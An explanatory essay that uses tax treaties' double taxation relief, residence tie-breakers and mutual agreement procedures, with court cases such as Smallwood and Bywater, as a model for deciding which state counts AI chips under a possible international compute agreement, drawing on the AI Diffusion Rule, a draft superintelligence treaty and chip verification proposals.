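# Double taxation relief and mutual agreement procedures as models for settling which state counts AI chips

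## How the same income, or the same chips, can be claimed by two states

Double taxation relief is the set of rules that two states use to settle which of them taxes income that both could tax, or how much each takes. Most are in bilateral tax treaties, which usually also contain a mutual agreement procedure (MAP), under which officials of the two governments negotiate when a taxpayer complains of tax that the treaty does not allow. According to the introduction to the United Nations' *Model Double Taxation Convention between Developed and Developing Countries* (2017), the League of Nations began this work, later international bodies continued it, and the main product has been a series of model treaties. Two governments can use a model as their draft and change what they dislike. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends that its member countries follow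 its own version, the OECD Model, and read it with an official commentary. The OECD (2025) counts the revision it adopted in November 2025 as the eleventh since 1992.

Computer chips could raise the same problem. Modern AI systems depend on very large numbers of specialised chips, and governments worried about AI may one day sign a compute agreement, an international agreement that limits, allocates or monitors states' AI computing capacity. Limiting each state's capacity requires an attribution rule, which decides which state's total includes a given chip. Without such a rule, or if two states interpret it differently, both can count the same chips, creating a double count. A counting gap occurs when each state leaves the chips for the other to count and neither does.

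### Residence and source

A state usually taxes income either because the person who earns it belongs to that state or because the income arises there. In tax treaties, the taxpayer's home state is called the residence state, and the state where the income arises is called the source state. A residence state typically claims tax on everything its residents earn, anywhere in the world, while a source state claims tax on income that arises within its borders, whoever earns it. Many states make both claims, so a person who lives in one such state and earns income in another faces tax claims from both.

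The OECD's *Commentary on Articles 23 A and 23 B* gives the example of a taxpayer who earns 100,000, of which 80,000 comes from the home state and 20,000 from abroad. The home state taxes the whole 100,000 at 35 per cent and collects 35,000. The source state taxes its 20,000 at 20 per cent and collects 4,000, for a total of 39,000. If the source state's rate is 40 per cent, the total is 43,000 and the foreign income is taxed at a combined 75 per cent. The overlap arises even though both states apply their laws correctly, because nobody designed their rules, each sensible on its own, to fit together.

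Two states can also both claim the same taxpayer as a resident. The OECD's *Commentary on Article 4* gives the case of a man whose permanent home, wife and children are in State A, but who has spent more than six months in State B. B's law treats him as a resident because of the length of his stay, so both states claim tax on his worldwide income. A company can also be resident in two states if one goes by where it is registered and the other by where its managers run it, although the OECD thinks this may be rare in practice.

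The treaty does not tell either state how to define a resident. Each state keeps its own law, and the treaty only determines which claim prevails when the two conflict. Similarly, states that disagree about what makes a chip "theirs" would not need a common definition, but they would need to agree on which state's claim prevails.

The *Commentary on Articles 23 A and 23 B* also lists a case in which the company is resident in neither of the states taxing it. A company from a third country has a branch in one state, the branch earns income from another, and both states tax that income. A treaty between the two states does not cover the company because it applies only to their own residents, but their officials may still negotiate about the double taxation. More than two states can also claim the same income. Lang (2021), in *Introduction to the Law of Double Taxation Conventions*, describes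 dividends that Germany and Belgium each tax on a limited basis, and that Italy, where the shareholder is fully liable to tax, would tax a third time if the treaties offered no remedy.

Differences in timing can also lead two states to claim the same income. In the OECD's example, an employee receives a stock option while living in one state, which taxes the benefit immediately. The employee then moves to a second state and exercises the option there, and the second state taxes the benefit too. The two states never regarded the employee as a resident at the same time, so a rule for choosing between two residences does not apply. Chips could be counted twice in the same way. If one state counts in January and its neighbour counts in July, both will count a shipment that moves from the first to the second in April, even though each has followed its own rule. Neither will count a shipment that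 moves in the other direction.

### One taxpayer or two

In all of these cases, one person pays tax twice. Tax lawyers call this juridical double taxation, and the standard OECD definition has four conditions: two or more states impose comparable taxes, on the same taxpayer, on the same subject matter, for identical periods. The man with a home in A and a long stay in B meets all four. The employee with the stock option arguably fails the condition of identical periods, which is partly why that case is awkward.

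Economic double taxation, by contrast, is Lang's term for the same income being taxed in the hands of different persons. It comes up constantly within corporate groups, because the companies in a group set the prices at which they sell to each other, which is called transfer pricing. Those prices determine how much profit appears in each country.

Suppose a group's company in state A makes a machine at a cost of 50 and sells it for 60 to a sister company in state B, which sells it to an outside customer for 100. A can tax a profit of 10 and B a profit of 40, which adds up to the 50 the group earned. A's tax office then objects that an unrelated buyer would have paid 80 for the machine. The OECD explains in its *Commentary on Article 9* that the treaty allows A to rewrite the company's accounts when dealings inside a group depart from open-market terms. A therefore taxes a profit of 30, but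 B has already taxed 40. Together the two states have taxed a profit of 70 when the group earned 50, even though neither company has paid tax twice on its own profit.

The treaty articles that give relief by exemption or credit deal only with juridical double taxation, and the OECD leaves states to solve economic double taxation in bilateral negotiations. The mutual agreement procedure covers both, as the OECD confirms in its *Commentary on Article 25*.

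### What a compute agreement would count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI work, and "cluster" to mean any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system. Most clusters are housed together in a large data centre, because communication between distant chips reduces efficiency. The paper argues that chips give governments a better means of governing AI than its other inputs do. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, so a government can count them and prevent someone from obtaining them. Large installations of chips also draw a lot of power and are hard to hide.

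Counting chips requires a common unit, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The H100-equivalent measures a mixed stock of chips by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, that would provide the same computing performance. A chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two.

An agreement might limit the size of training runs or the number of chips each state has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes as one example a ceiling on the computation used in a single training run, the process by which an AI system learns from data. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, along with ways of shifting AI development between countries or changing its overall pace, though they disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable. A ceiling on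 training runs can apply to a run wherever it happens and whoever pays for it, so the question of whose chips they are is secondary. Under a cap on the number of chips per state, the parties would first have to settle which chips belong to which state.

Verifying where chips are does not settle which state counts them. Scher and Thiergart treat finding the chips as the starting point and describe two methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay put. Or the chips' rough location could be worked out from how long they take to respond to servers around the world, though this would probably need better protection against tampering than chips have now. Even if either method worked perfectly, it would establish only how many chips are in a given building. Two governments could accept that finding and still disagree about whose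 total the chips go in, just as two tax offices can agree on all the facts about a person and both call him a resident.

Three states can each have a reasonable claim to count the same chips, or a reasonable excuse not to. The host state, where the chips physically are, can send inspectors and cut off the power. The owner state, where the company that owns the chips is incorporated or headquartered, can use its law over the company to influence who rents the chips and where the next ones go. The user state is home to the customer that runs work on the chips, often through a cloud service and from thousands of kilometres away. It may be the state that matters if the worry is about who ends up with a powerful AI system.

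The tax categories fit this only in part. The host state looks like a source state and the owner state like a residence state. A company incorporated in one country and headquartered in another would have two owner states, just as a taxpayer can have two residences. The user state has no obvious counterpart. It can also be unclear which state is the host. A cluster may spread over several sites under the definition that Sastry and colleagues use, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act effectively as one. If such a cluster straddled a border, counting chip by chip would still give a definite answer, but a rule that assigns whole clusters would not.

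### A cluster with three claimants

In a hypothetical case, a company from owner state O has a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in host state H and rents it to a developer in user state U. Not counting this cluster, H has 180,000 H100-equivalents and a cap of 250,000, while O has 920,000 and a cap of 1,000,000.

Leaving U aside, the true total for H and O is 180,000 plus 920,000 plus the 100,000 in the cluster, or 1,200,000 chips. The two caps add up to 1,250,000, so together they can accommodate every chip. The totals the two states report depend on who counts the cluster.

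| Who counts the cluster | H's total (cap 250,000) | O's total (cap 1,000,000) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 280,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Neither | 180,000 | 920,000 | 1,100,000 |
| H alone | 280,000 | 920,000 | 1,200,000 |
| O alone | 180,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 60,000 to H, 40,000 to O | 240,000 | 960,000 | 1,200,000 |

If both states count the cluster, both exceed their caps and their combined count is 50,000 above the joint ceiling, although the real stock is 50,000 below it. The smallest cut that would bring both into compliance is 30,000 chips from the cluster. H would then be at its cap and O at 990,000. The real stock would fall to 1,170,000, even though the chips removed had fit under the joint ceiling.

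The counting gap is worse than a double count, at least for anyone who wants the caps to hold, because a double count gives someone a reason to complain. With the gap, H appears to have room for 70,000 more chips and O for 80,000. If both fill that room, the real stock rises to 1,350,000, which is 100,000 over the joint ceiling, but both states appear compliant in their reports.

Counting each chip exactly once is not enough, either. If the whole 100,000-chip cluster goes to H, H is 30,000 over its cap, and if it all goes to O, O is 20,000 over. So each state wants the chips counted as the other's, whereas a tax office normally wants the income for itself. Giving 60,000 to H and 40,000 to O would keep both within their caps, as would any split that gives H between 20,000 and 70,000. But neither the location nor the ownership of the chips determines which split is right, so somebody has to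 choose one. Two states that agree to split the cluster can still report shares that don't add up. If H reports its own share as 50,000 and O reports its own as 40,000, 10,000 chips go uncounted. The machine sale between sister companies had the same kind of mismatch, except that there the two figures added up to more than the whole.

If U counts too, the same chips could appear in three totals, like the dividends in Germany, Belgium and Italy. When H and O both count the cluster on the same day, they count one company's chips twice, which is close to juridical double taxation. But when O counts the owner's chips and U counts the computing power that its developer rents, the same capacity appears under two companies' names, as in economic double taxation. That overlap would be harder to spot, because O might list serial numbers and U hours of computing time, and an official who compared the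 two lists would see no matching entries.

Tax treaties offer four ways to handle such disputes. A tie-breaker is a test, or an ordered series of tests, that assigns a taxpayer resident in two states to one of them. Under relief by exemption or credit, the residence state gives up some or all of its own tax on income that the source state may tax. In the mutual agreement procedure, each state's designated officials, called its competent authority, look for a solution that both sides can accept. The OECD's *Manual on Effective Mutual Agreement Procedures (2026 Edition)* describes this as a government-to-government process. Arbitration, in the form set out in the OECD's *Commentary on Article 25*, gives an independent decision on the points that those officials have failed to settle.

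## What existing rules and proposals count, and for which state

No compute agreement is in force, so no two governments have had to settle which state's total includes a cluster like the one that O's company owns in H and rents to a developer in U. Two published texts are similar enough to such an agreement to test on this example. In January 2025 the US government capped most countries' imports of advanced AI chips. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a full draft treaty. Both texts link chips to states, but they use different tests and have different purposes.

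### A ceiling for each country

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a unilateral US export regulation. Buyers in the United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could expect approval for their chips. Buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. The rule allocated each remaining country 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed in US export law, for 2025 to 2027. An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the allocation equaled about 49,900 H100s. A country whose government gave the United States certain assurances could receive up to twice as much.

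To work out how much of an allocation was left, the department would add up the chips "licensed to each destination", which attributes them by location. If H had been one of the capped countries, the cluster would have counted towards H's allocation, whoever owned it, and not towards O's or U's. It would not have fit, because it exceeds even the doubled allocation by about 250 chips.

A tally of licences can still differ from the number of chips in a country. The tally rises when chips arrive, but the provision on country allocations has no way to lower it when they leave. On that wording, if O's company moved the cluster to a neighbouring capped country under a second licence, the same chips would count against both H's allocation and the neighbour's. The department also left out all chips exported before 2025. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could receive roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents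 a year that would not appear in the tally.

The licensing policy had another overlap. Under one provision, officials would presume approval for exports to companies headquartered in the 19 favoured countries. Under another, exports to a capped country counted against that country's allocation, and officials would refuse further licences once it ran out. A German company building a data centre in H would have fallen under both. Once H's allocation ran out, the company's headquarters would have favoured approval and the location of its chips would have required refusal, and the licensing section did not rank the two provisions. This resembles the conflict between residence and source in tax law, except that a single department wrote both rules.

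### Limits on where a company could put its chips

Big data-centre operators could apply for a company-wide authorisation, either national or universal, instead of individual licences.

A national authorisation let one company install chips in one country, up to a limit that rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The Department of Commerce wrote that these amounts "do not count towards or impact country allocations". The country allocation therefore capped only the chips that arrived by one legal route. If O's company had held a national authorisation for H, it could have installed the whole cluster there from the first quarter of 2026 without using any of H's allocation. By 2027, a capped country could have hosted about 320,000 H100-equivalents from a single company, with none of them counted against its allocation.

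A universal authorisation was open only to companies headquartered in the 19 favoured countries. Its limits were percentages of all the AI computing power "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities" worldwide. A company could put no more than 25 per cent of this outside the 19 countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. Under the 7 per cent limit, O's company could have put 100,000 chips in H only if it owned about 1.43 million worldwide, which is more than O's entire total in the example, even with the cluster included.

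The regulation exempted chips under a national authorisation from the host's allocation, but it doesn't say whether chips under a universal authorisation counted. They probably didn't, since the department was adding up licences and the authorisation replaced a licence. But an official who wanted to count them could point out that the drafters exempted only national authorisations. If they did count, a cluster in H would have reduced both H's remaining allocation and the amount the company could still install abroad.

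The customer's home state also mattered, although nobody kept a total for each state. A company with either kind of authorisation needed permission to train the most advanced class of AI model "as Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) for an entity headquartered outside of" the 19 countries. Infrastructure-as-a-service means renting out computing power through the cloud. If U was outside the group, its developer would have needed US approval to train such a model on the cluster, but could still have run existing models. Companies with national authorisations also had to give the department a list of their current customers, which would have been a starting point for a count by user state.

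One regulation used location for the country tallies, ownership for the company percentages and the customer's headquarters for the training restriction. This was workable because one department administered the whole regulation and could decide what to do when the tests gave different results. Two governments applying the same text would have made that decision separately.

The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and US controls since then have worked through licences and restrictions on particular buyers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that US export rules did not directly regulate access through the cloud as of July 2026. That began to change on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese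 entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If U were China, such a restriction would directly affect the cluster in H, although the chips would be neither in China's territory nor owned by China. It would limit what U's developer can rent without giving U a total.

### A draft treaty that relies on jurisdiction

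*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement meant to stop anyone from building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a ceiling that the example cluster could reach in under six hours at half its full speed. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that a government has declared to a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, and would be monitored.

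Each party has to arrange this for the clusters "within their jurisdiction". The draft defines 17 terms, but not jurisdiction. States ordinarily claim jurisdiction over what is on their territory and over companies formed under their law, so H would clearly answer for the cluster, and O arguably would as well. U has a duty under the ban on large training runs, because each party must also stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from conducting one, and U's developer is such an entity.

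Scher and colleagues seem to want this overlap, at least in their rules on research. Their example is a company in one jurisdiction that hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, and they want each state to be responsible for stopping its part. Overlap makes sense for a ban, because if U's developer starts a forbidden training run, three governments with a duty to stop it are better than one. Since the draft doesn't cap the number of chips in each country, leaving jurisdiction vague does little harm.

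Which state the chips count toward would matter more if the parties later wanted to divide chip production among countries. One article of the draft treaty lets its Executive Council limit the world's annual production of AI chips. To divide that production, the parties would have to decide whether 100,000 new chips for the cluster come out of H's share or O's, and the draft has no rule for this.

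Some practical provisions point to the host state. When the Executive Council orders an inspection of a suspicious site, the nation where the site is located must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The register of clusters must include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. If H and O both registered the cluster, the technical body could spot the duplicate by comparing the entries. A counting gap would be harder to spot because the cluster would be in neither state's register.

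The draft also deals fairly well with chips that move. Parties must give 14 days' notice of a transfer, and the technical body must approve it. For a shipment across a border, the sending and receiving states both coordinate with that body. They also update their registers at least every 90 days. If two states counted the same shipment because one counts in January and the other in July, someone would probably notice. Broken chips stay on the register until somebody certifies their destruction. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, lost, failed and relocated chips stopped counting against a company's national allocation.

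Taiwan is a harder case because Beijing and Taipei would not agree on whose jurisdiction its data centres are in. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even if the chips were inspected, the parties to a treaty with national caps would still have to decide whether to count them towards China's total.

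If H and O disagree over the cluster, the draft's article on disputes lets the state with a concern notify the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the matter can go to the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council can ask the technical body for documents and recommendations. If the council finds a violation, it can require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. The article does not provide for a court or an arbitrator.

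The council acts by consensus, so either of its members, the United States or China, can block a decision. This may be tolerable when H and O are smaller countries and neither member has a stake in the outcome. But the United States and China have most of the leading AI developers, and if they disagreed about a cluster, they would have to settle the dispute themselves, with nothing in the article to break a deadlock. The draft's timetable is also designed for suspected cheating, where five days may be a long time. If H and O disagree only about whose total should include the cluster, they have no legal test to apply after the five days.

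Scher and colleagues describe their text as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. They expect real negotiators to fill in much of the detail.

### What the verification papers measure

A growing technical literature proposes ways to check compliance with an agreement on AI. These methods could supply evidence for counting chips by location, ownership or use, but some are more developed than others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include a registry of where chips are, but only two include identity checks on the customers of companies that rent out computing power.

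Avellar and Grunewald describe verifying location by having inspectors visit a data centre and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the records. They note that the US government's existing records suit this purpose poorly, because licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments rather than what is on site now. H's officials could therefore support a total of 280,000 chips with an inspection, but not with shipping records alone.

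Ownership takes more paperwork to establish. Chips often pass through distributors and resellers before they reach a data centre, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect the buyer's corporate structure, including its parent companies, the people who ultimately benefit from it and everyone's percentage share. Officials would then know who owns the cluster, but they might still not know which state the owner belongs to. If investors from O hold 55 per cent of the company and a fund from H holds 45 per cent, for example, it may be unclear whether the company counts as O's. The Diffusion Rule decided this by where the ultimate parent company had its headquarters. A compute agreement would need a test of this kind.

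The same paper proposes measuring use by auditing how much computing each cloud customer receives. The cloud provider would multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips, and report the results twice a year to the US export authority or an accredited auditor. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second, so if U's developer ran all 100,000 H100-equivalents at half speed for 90 days, the total would be about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. That is nearly 400 times the draft treaty's ceiling for a single training run. Providers would have to share information with one another, because a customer could hide part of its use by spreading the work over several of them.

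That figure measures work done over a period, whereas a cap on chips applies to what a state has at a given moment. Avellar and Grunewald make the same distinction and suggest that the computing power available to a customer at one time is a suitable measure for limiting what providers may supply. On that basis, U's total would include 100,000 H100-equivalents only while the rental lasts. U could therefore go over a cap in March and be back under it in June even if no chips moved.

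Other papers are about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping in which a data centre logs its chips' activities, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely separate ways to check such claims, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. It concentrates on activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would include the cluster in H. If the checks worked, H, O and U would all know which models the developer had trained, and the answer would be the same whether the cluster belonged to H's total or to O's.

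None of these papers has a rule for choosing between the two, and they mostly state the limits of their scope. Baker and colleagues cover compliance with technical rules and leave it to others to work out which rules would serve a government's aims. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international agreement into the rules themselves, the institutions that enforce them and settle disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. They address only the technical means and say that "Legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions are not assessed." Attribution falls under the other two parts, because it needs a rule and a way to settle disputes about that rule. Avellar and Grunewald write mainly for the US export authority, which can decide such questions by itself, although they hope that international agreements could use their methods later.

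### How much the choice of rule changes a country's total

In the example, moving the cluster from O's total to H's raises H's total by 56 per cent, from 180,000 to 280,000. Moving it the other way raises O's total by 11 per cent, from 920,000 to 1,020,000. The choice of rule will usually matter more to a small host than to a large owner. It could matter most to a user state with no data centres, whose total would go from zero to 100,000 under a rule based on use.

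The Diffusion Rule's percentages suggest how large the shifts could be. A US company with a universal authorisation could have put up to half of its computing power abroad. At that limit, its contribution to the US total would be twice as large under an ownership rule as under a location rule. A company with two million H100-equivalents, based in one of the favoured countries, could have put up to 7 per cent of them, or 140,000, in a single capped country. That is nearly three times the capped country's ordinary allocation.

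Public data show who owns AI chips much better than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But the facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only about three million chips, or 15 per cent of the world total.

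An outsider adding up national totals could therefore assign more than five times as many chips by ownership as by location, and would still have to decide which state each company belongs to. For most of the world's chips, nobody can use these figures to compare a country's total under the two rules, so how much any country's total would change remains a guess. Governments could do better, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities it could confirm from public sources, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

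Most verification proposals start from a registry of chip locations, which suits a rule that assigns chips to the host state, but the existing evidence suits a rule that assigns them to the owner state. Negotiators would run into this mismatch early. A government that wanted to know before signing how a location rule would affect it would first have to do a lot of counting, and its rivals would have little public information to check the result against.

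### Where negotiations stand

As of the end of November 2026, governments do not appear to be negotiating a compute agreement. The nearest thing is a regular dialogue on AI, which the United States and China agreed to in September and the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention limiting, allocating or counting chips.

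In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it does not address how much computing power a country may have. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Meanwhile the US government has been tightening its restrictions on the chips that Chinese customers can buy or rent. Washington currently decides alone which foreign data centres and customers its chip controls cover, without needing China's agreement on whose chips they are.

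## Tie-breaker rules for dual residence

The United States can decide alone which chips its export rules cover, but if two governments both had to count the same cluster, they would need a rule for deciding which of them counts it. The OECD's model tax treaty has such a rule in Article 4, for people and companies that two states both treat as resident. According to BDO's *The 2025 Update on the OECD Model Tax Convention*, the November 2025 revision changed the wording of only Article 25, so the 2017 wording of Article 4 still stands.

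### How the rule works for a person

Article 4(2) has five steps. Officials take them in order and stop at the first one that gives a single state.

1. **Permanent home.** The person is a resident only of the state where he has a permanent home available to him.
2. **Centre of vital interests.** If he has a permanent home in both states, he belongs to the one with which his personal and economic relations are closer.
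3. **Habitual abode.** If nobody can determine that centre, or if he has no permanent home in either state, he belongs to the state where he habitually lives.
4. **Nationality.** If he habitually lives in both states or in neither, he belongs to the state of which he is a national.
5. **Mutual agreement.** If he is a national of both or of neither, the competent authorities settle the question between them.

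The treaty defines none of these tests, as *Developments in the Analysis of the Tie-Breaker Rules for Individuals* points out, so most of the detail comes from the OECD's commentary. A permanent home can be a house, a flat or a rented room, as long as the person keeps it for lasting use and not for a short stay. The OECD (2017) update added that a house is not available to its owner while an unrelated tenant has possession of it. For habitual abode, officials consider how often, how long and how regularly the person stays in each state, over a long enough period to show a pattern.

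In the OECD's example, a man has a home and family in state A and makes a long stay in state B. If he lives in hotels in B, his only permanent home is in A, so the first test makes him a resident of A however many months he was away. If he takes a long lease on a flat in B and starts a business there, he has two permanent homes, and officials have to compare his ties to each state. He probably still counts as a resident of A, because the OECD's commentary treats keeping the old home, where he has always lived and where his family is, as a sign that the centre of his life has not moved.

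Now suppose that his family divides its time between the two homes and he has a business in each state. His centre of vital interests may be impossible to determine. If he spends three days a week in A and four in B all year round, he arguably has a habitual abode in both, and the next test is his nationality. If he is a national of both states, officials from A and B have to agree on where he is resident.

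The order of the tests matters because the first one to give an answer decides the case. A citizen of B who works there for nine months a year, but whose only permanent home is in A, is a resident of A under the treaty, even if the three remaining tests all favour B. If nationality came first, he would be a resident of B regardless of how he lives. Putting the home first also saves work, since it is usually easier to establish where someone has a permanent home than where their life is centred.

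The drafting history in the OECD's *Article 4* records that a 1995 revision made a person a resident "only" of the state that wins the tie-breaker, but left the word out in one place, which the OECD corrected in 1997. Without "only", a rule that makes somebody a resident of A doesn't expressly stop him from being a resident of B as well, so a rule for chips would need the same word.

The two states' authorities negotiate only if every fact on the list fits both states or neither, so few people should need this step. Negotiation is slower than an arbitrary rule such as a coin toss, but it lets officials consider things that the list leaves out. The Model requires the authorities to settle an individual's case, but only to try to settle a company's.

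### Where somebody really runs a company

Companies don't have homes or families, so they need a different test from individuals. Until 2017 the Model assigned a company resident in both states to the one containing its "place of effective management". From 2000 the commentary described this as the place where people in substance make the key management and commercial decisions that the business needs. A company could have several places of management but only one place of effective management at a time. The commentary also said that the place of effective management would ordinarily be where the board of directors made its decisions, but the OECD removed that sentence in 2008.

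The Court of Appeal case *HM Revenue and Customs v Smallwood & Anor* (2010) shows how much can depend on this test. Trevor Smallwood had set up a family trust whose shares had risen a good deal in value. The trustee was a company in Jersey, and Smallwood would have owed British tax on the gain if it had sold the shares. On the advice of accountants KPMG in Bristol, he replaced the trustee on 19 December 2000 with a company in Mauritius. The new trustee sold the shares in January and resigned on 2 March 2001. Smallwood and his wife took over as trustees before the British tax year ended on 5 April.

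The plan relied on having British trustees for part of the year, which took the trust outside the rule that would otherwise have made Smallwood liable for tax. It also relied on the treaty between Britain and Mauritius, under which only the state where the seller was resident could tax a gain on shares. Mauritius did not tax capital gains, so if the trust was resident there under the treaty, neither state would tax the £6.8 million gain.

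The trustees argued that only the day of the sale mattered, and that they were resident in Mauritius on that day. All three judges rejected this "snapshot" approach. Lord Justice Patten reasoned that the treaty dealt with two tax claims on the same gain, whichever period of residence each state relied on. The tie-breaker therefore applied even though the trustees had been resident first in Mauritius and then in Britain. This ruling applies the tie-breaker more broadly than the OECD's stock-option example, where the two residences were also consecutive.

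The judges then split two to one in Britain's favour over where effective management had been. Patten, dissenting, thought it was in Mauritius, because the directors there had considered the sale themselves and could have refused to go ahead. Lord Justice Hughes, with whom Lord Justice Ward agreed, thought the question concerned the trust as a continuing body, not the company that had been its trustee for about ten weeks. Smallwood's advisers had devised and directed the scheme from Britain and had always planned to bring the trust back within the year.

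In *Geoffrey Richard Haworth & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the Court of Appeal followed Smallwood in a dispute over three trusts that had used the same kind of scheme. Lord Justice Newey accepted that the Mauritian trustees had genuinely made the decisions and had broken no duty. But the people who appointed them had done so for a short period, confident of what they would decide, and the trustees were "playing their parts in a script which had been written by others". He also said that taking advice from London would not by itself put a trust's management there. According to Chambers' *Establishing POEM for overseas trusts*, the British tax authority may now use the decision under other treaties and against companies and partnerships.

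The pretence was much cruder in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), decided by the High Court of Australia. Four companies profited from trading shares on the Australian exchange. Three claimed that a director in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, ran them, and the fourth claimed that its directors ran it from Samoa. The trial judge found that Vanda Gould, a man in Sydney, controlled all four and made every important decision. The Swiss director's role was "fake", and "nothing happened in Neuchâtel but the generation of pieces of paper". In Samoa, local staff wrote down what Gould told them to do.

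The companies lost, but four of the five judges did not decide what effective management means. They applied the Australian residence test of "central management and control", because the companies' lawyers had conceded that effective management would be in Australia if that test was met. Only Justice Gordon analysed the treaties. She reasoned that "effective" requires a court to look beyond the location of a company's formal bodies, and that a tie-breaker would work poorly if it depended on where directors met.

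Her judgment also shows that "effective management" can be understood in different ways. The parties agreed that under Swiss domestic law, a company's effective management is where people make its day-to-day business decisions, and that strategic decisions carry less weight, whereas the OECD's commentary gives priority to the key decisions. Gould made both kinds in Sydney, so the difference did not affect the result. But if a company had its daily managers in Zurich and made its strategic decisions in Sydney, each state could claim the company by applying its own lawyers' understanding of the term.

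### Replacing the test with an agreement

The 2017 update gave the decision about dual-resident companies to the competent authorities. Article 4(3) now requires them to "endeavour" to agree on one state, considering the company's place of effective management, its place of incorporation and any other relevant factors. The commentary's examples include where the board usually meets, where the chief executive usually works, where the headquarters are and where the company keeps its accounts. Officials can also consider whether choosing one state would help the company misuse the treaty. The OECD (2017) adopted the change from its project against improper claims to treaty benefits, after seeing tax-avoidance schemes that used dual-resident companies.

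The OECD's 2016 multilateral convention (MLI) amends many bilateral tax treaties at once. Its Article 4 makes this change in existing treaties unless one of the two states has opted out. Irish Revenue explains that most of Ireland's treaties had used the old test, and that where the new rule applies, a dual-resident company is no longer automatically assigned to one state. *Netherlands*, by Bouwman and Mulder, reports that the country had 22 treaties under the MLI soon after it took effect there in January 2020, and describes how the Dutch authorities dealt with companies that were already dual residents.

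If the authorities do not agree, the company gets no relief or exemption under the treaty except what they choose to allow. Suppose a company incorporated in A is run from B, where it earns its entire profit of 1,000,000. A taxes companies at 25 per cent and B at 20 per cent. Under the old test the company was resident in B, so A could not tax the profit and the bill was 200,000. Without an agreement, A can also tax the profit, and the bill rises to 450,000 unless A's own law gives some relief. The company may also lose the lower rates that treaties set for dividends, interest and royalties.

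The argument for the old test is that a company could work out its own position in advance and go to court if a tax office disagreed, without waiting for two governments to reach a decision. Under the new rule, the authorities have no duty to reach an agreement. If they fail to, the company bears the cost, and both treasuries may collect more tax. States that prefer the old test can still write it into their treaties, and the commentary provides wording.

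The argument for case-by-case agreement is that companies can arrange their affairs to meet any fixed test. If the test depends on where the board meets, directors will fly to the country that suits the company and document the meeting there. Such a meeting matters much less when officials can consider all the circumstances, including why the company arranged itself as it did. Uncertainty about treaty relief also gives companies a reason to avoid dual residence altogether.

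The old test was less certain in practice than its supporters claim. In Bywater, the companies' lawyers warned that judging substance over form would bring uncertainty and more litigation. The majority replied that a board that thinks for itself is easy to tell from one that only rubber-stamps. The distinction was easy to draw for Gould's companies, but harder for the Mauritian trustees, who had thought for themselves and had also done exactly what everyone expected. The three judges in Smallwood disagreed about the result on the same findings of fact. In Haworth, the Court of Appeal gave its judgment in July 2025, almost 25 years after the trusts sold their shares in August 2000.

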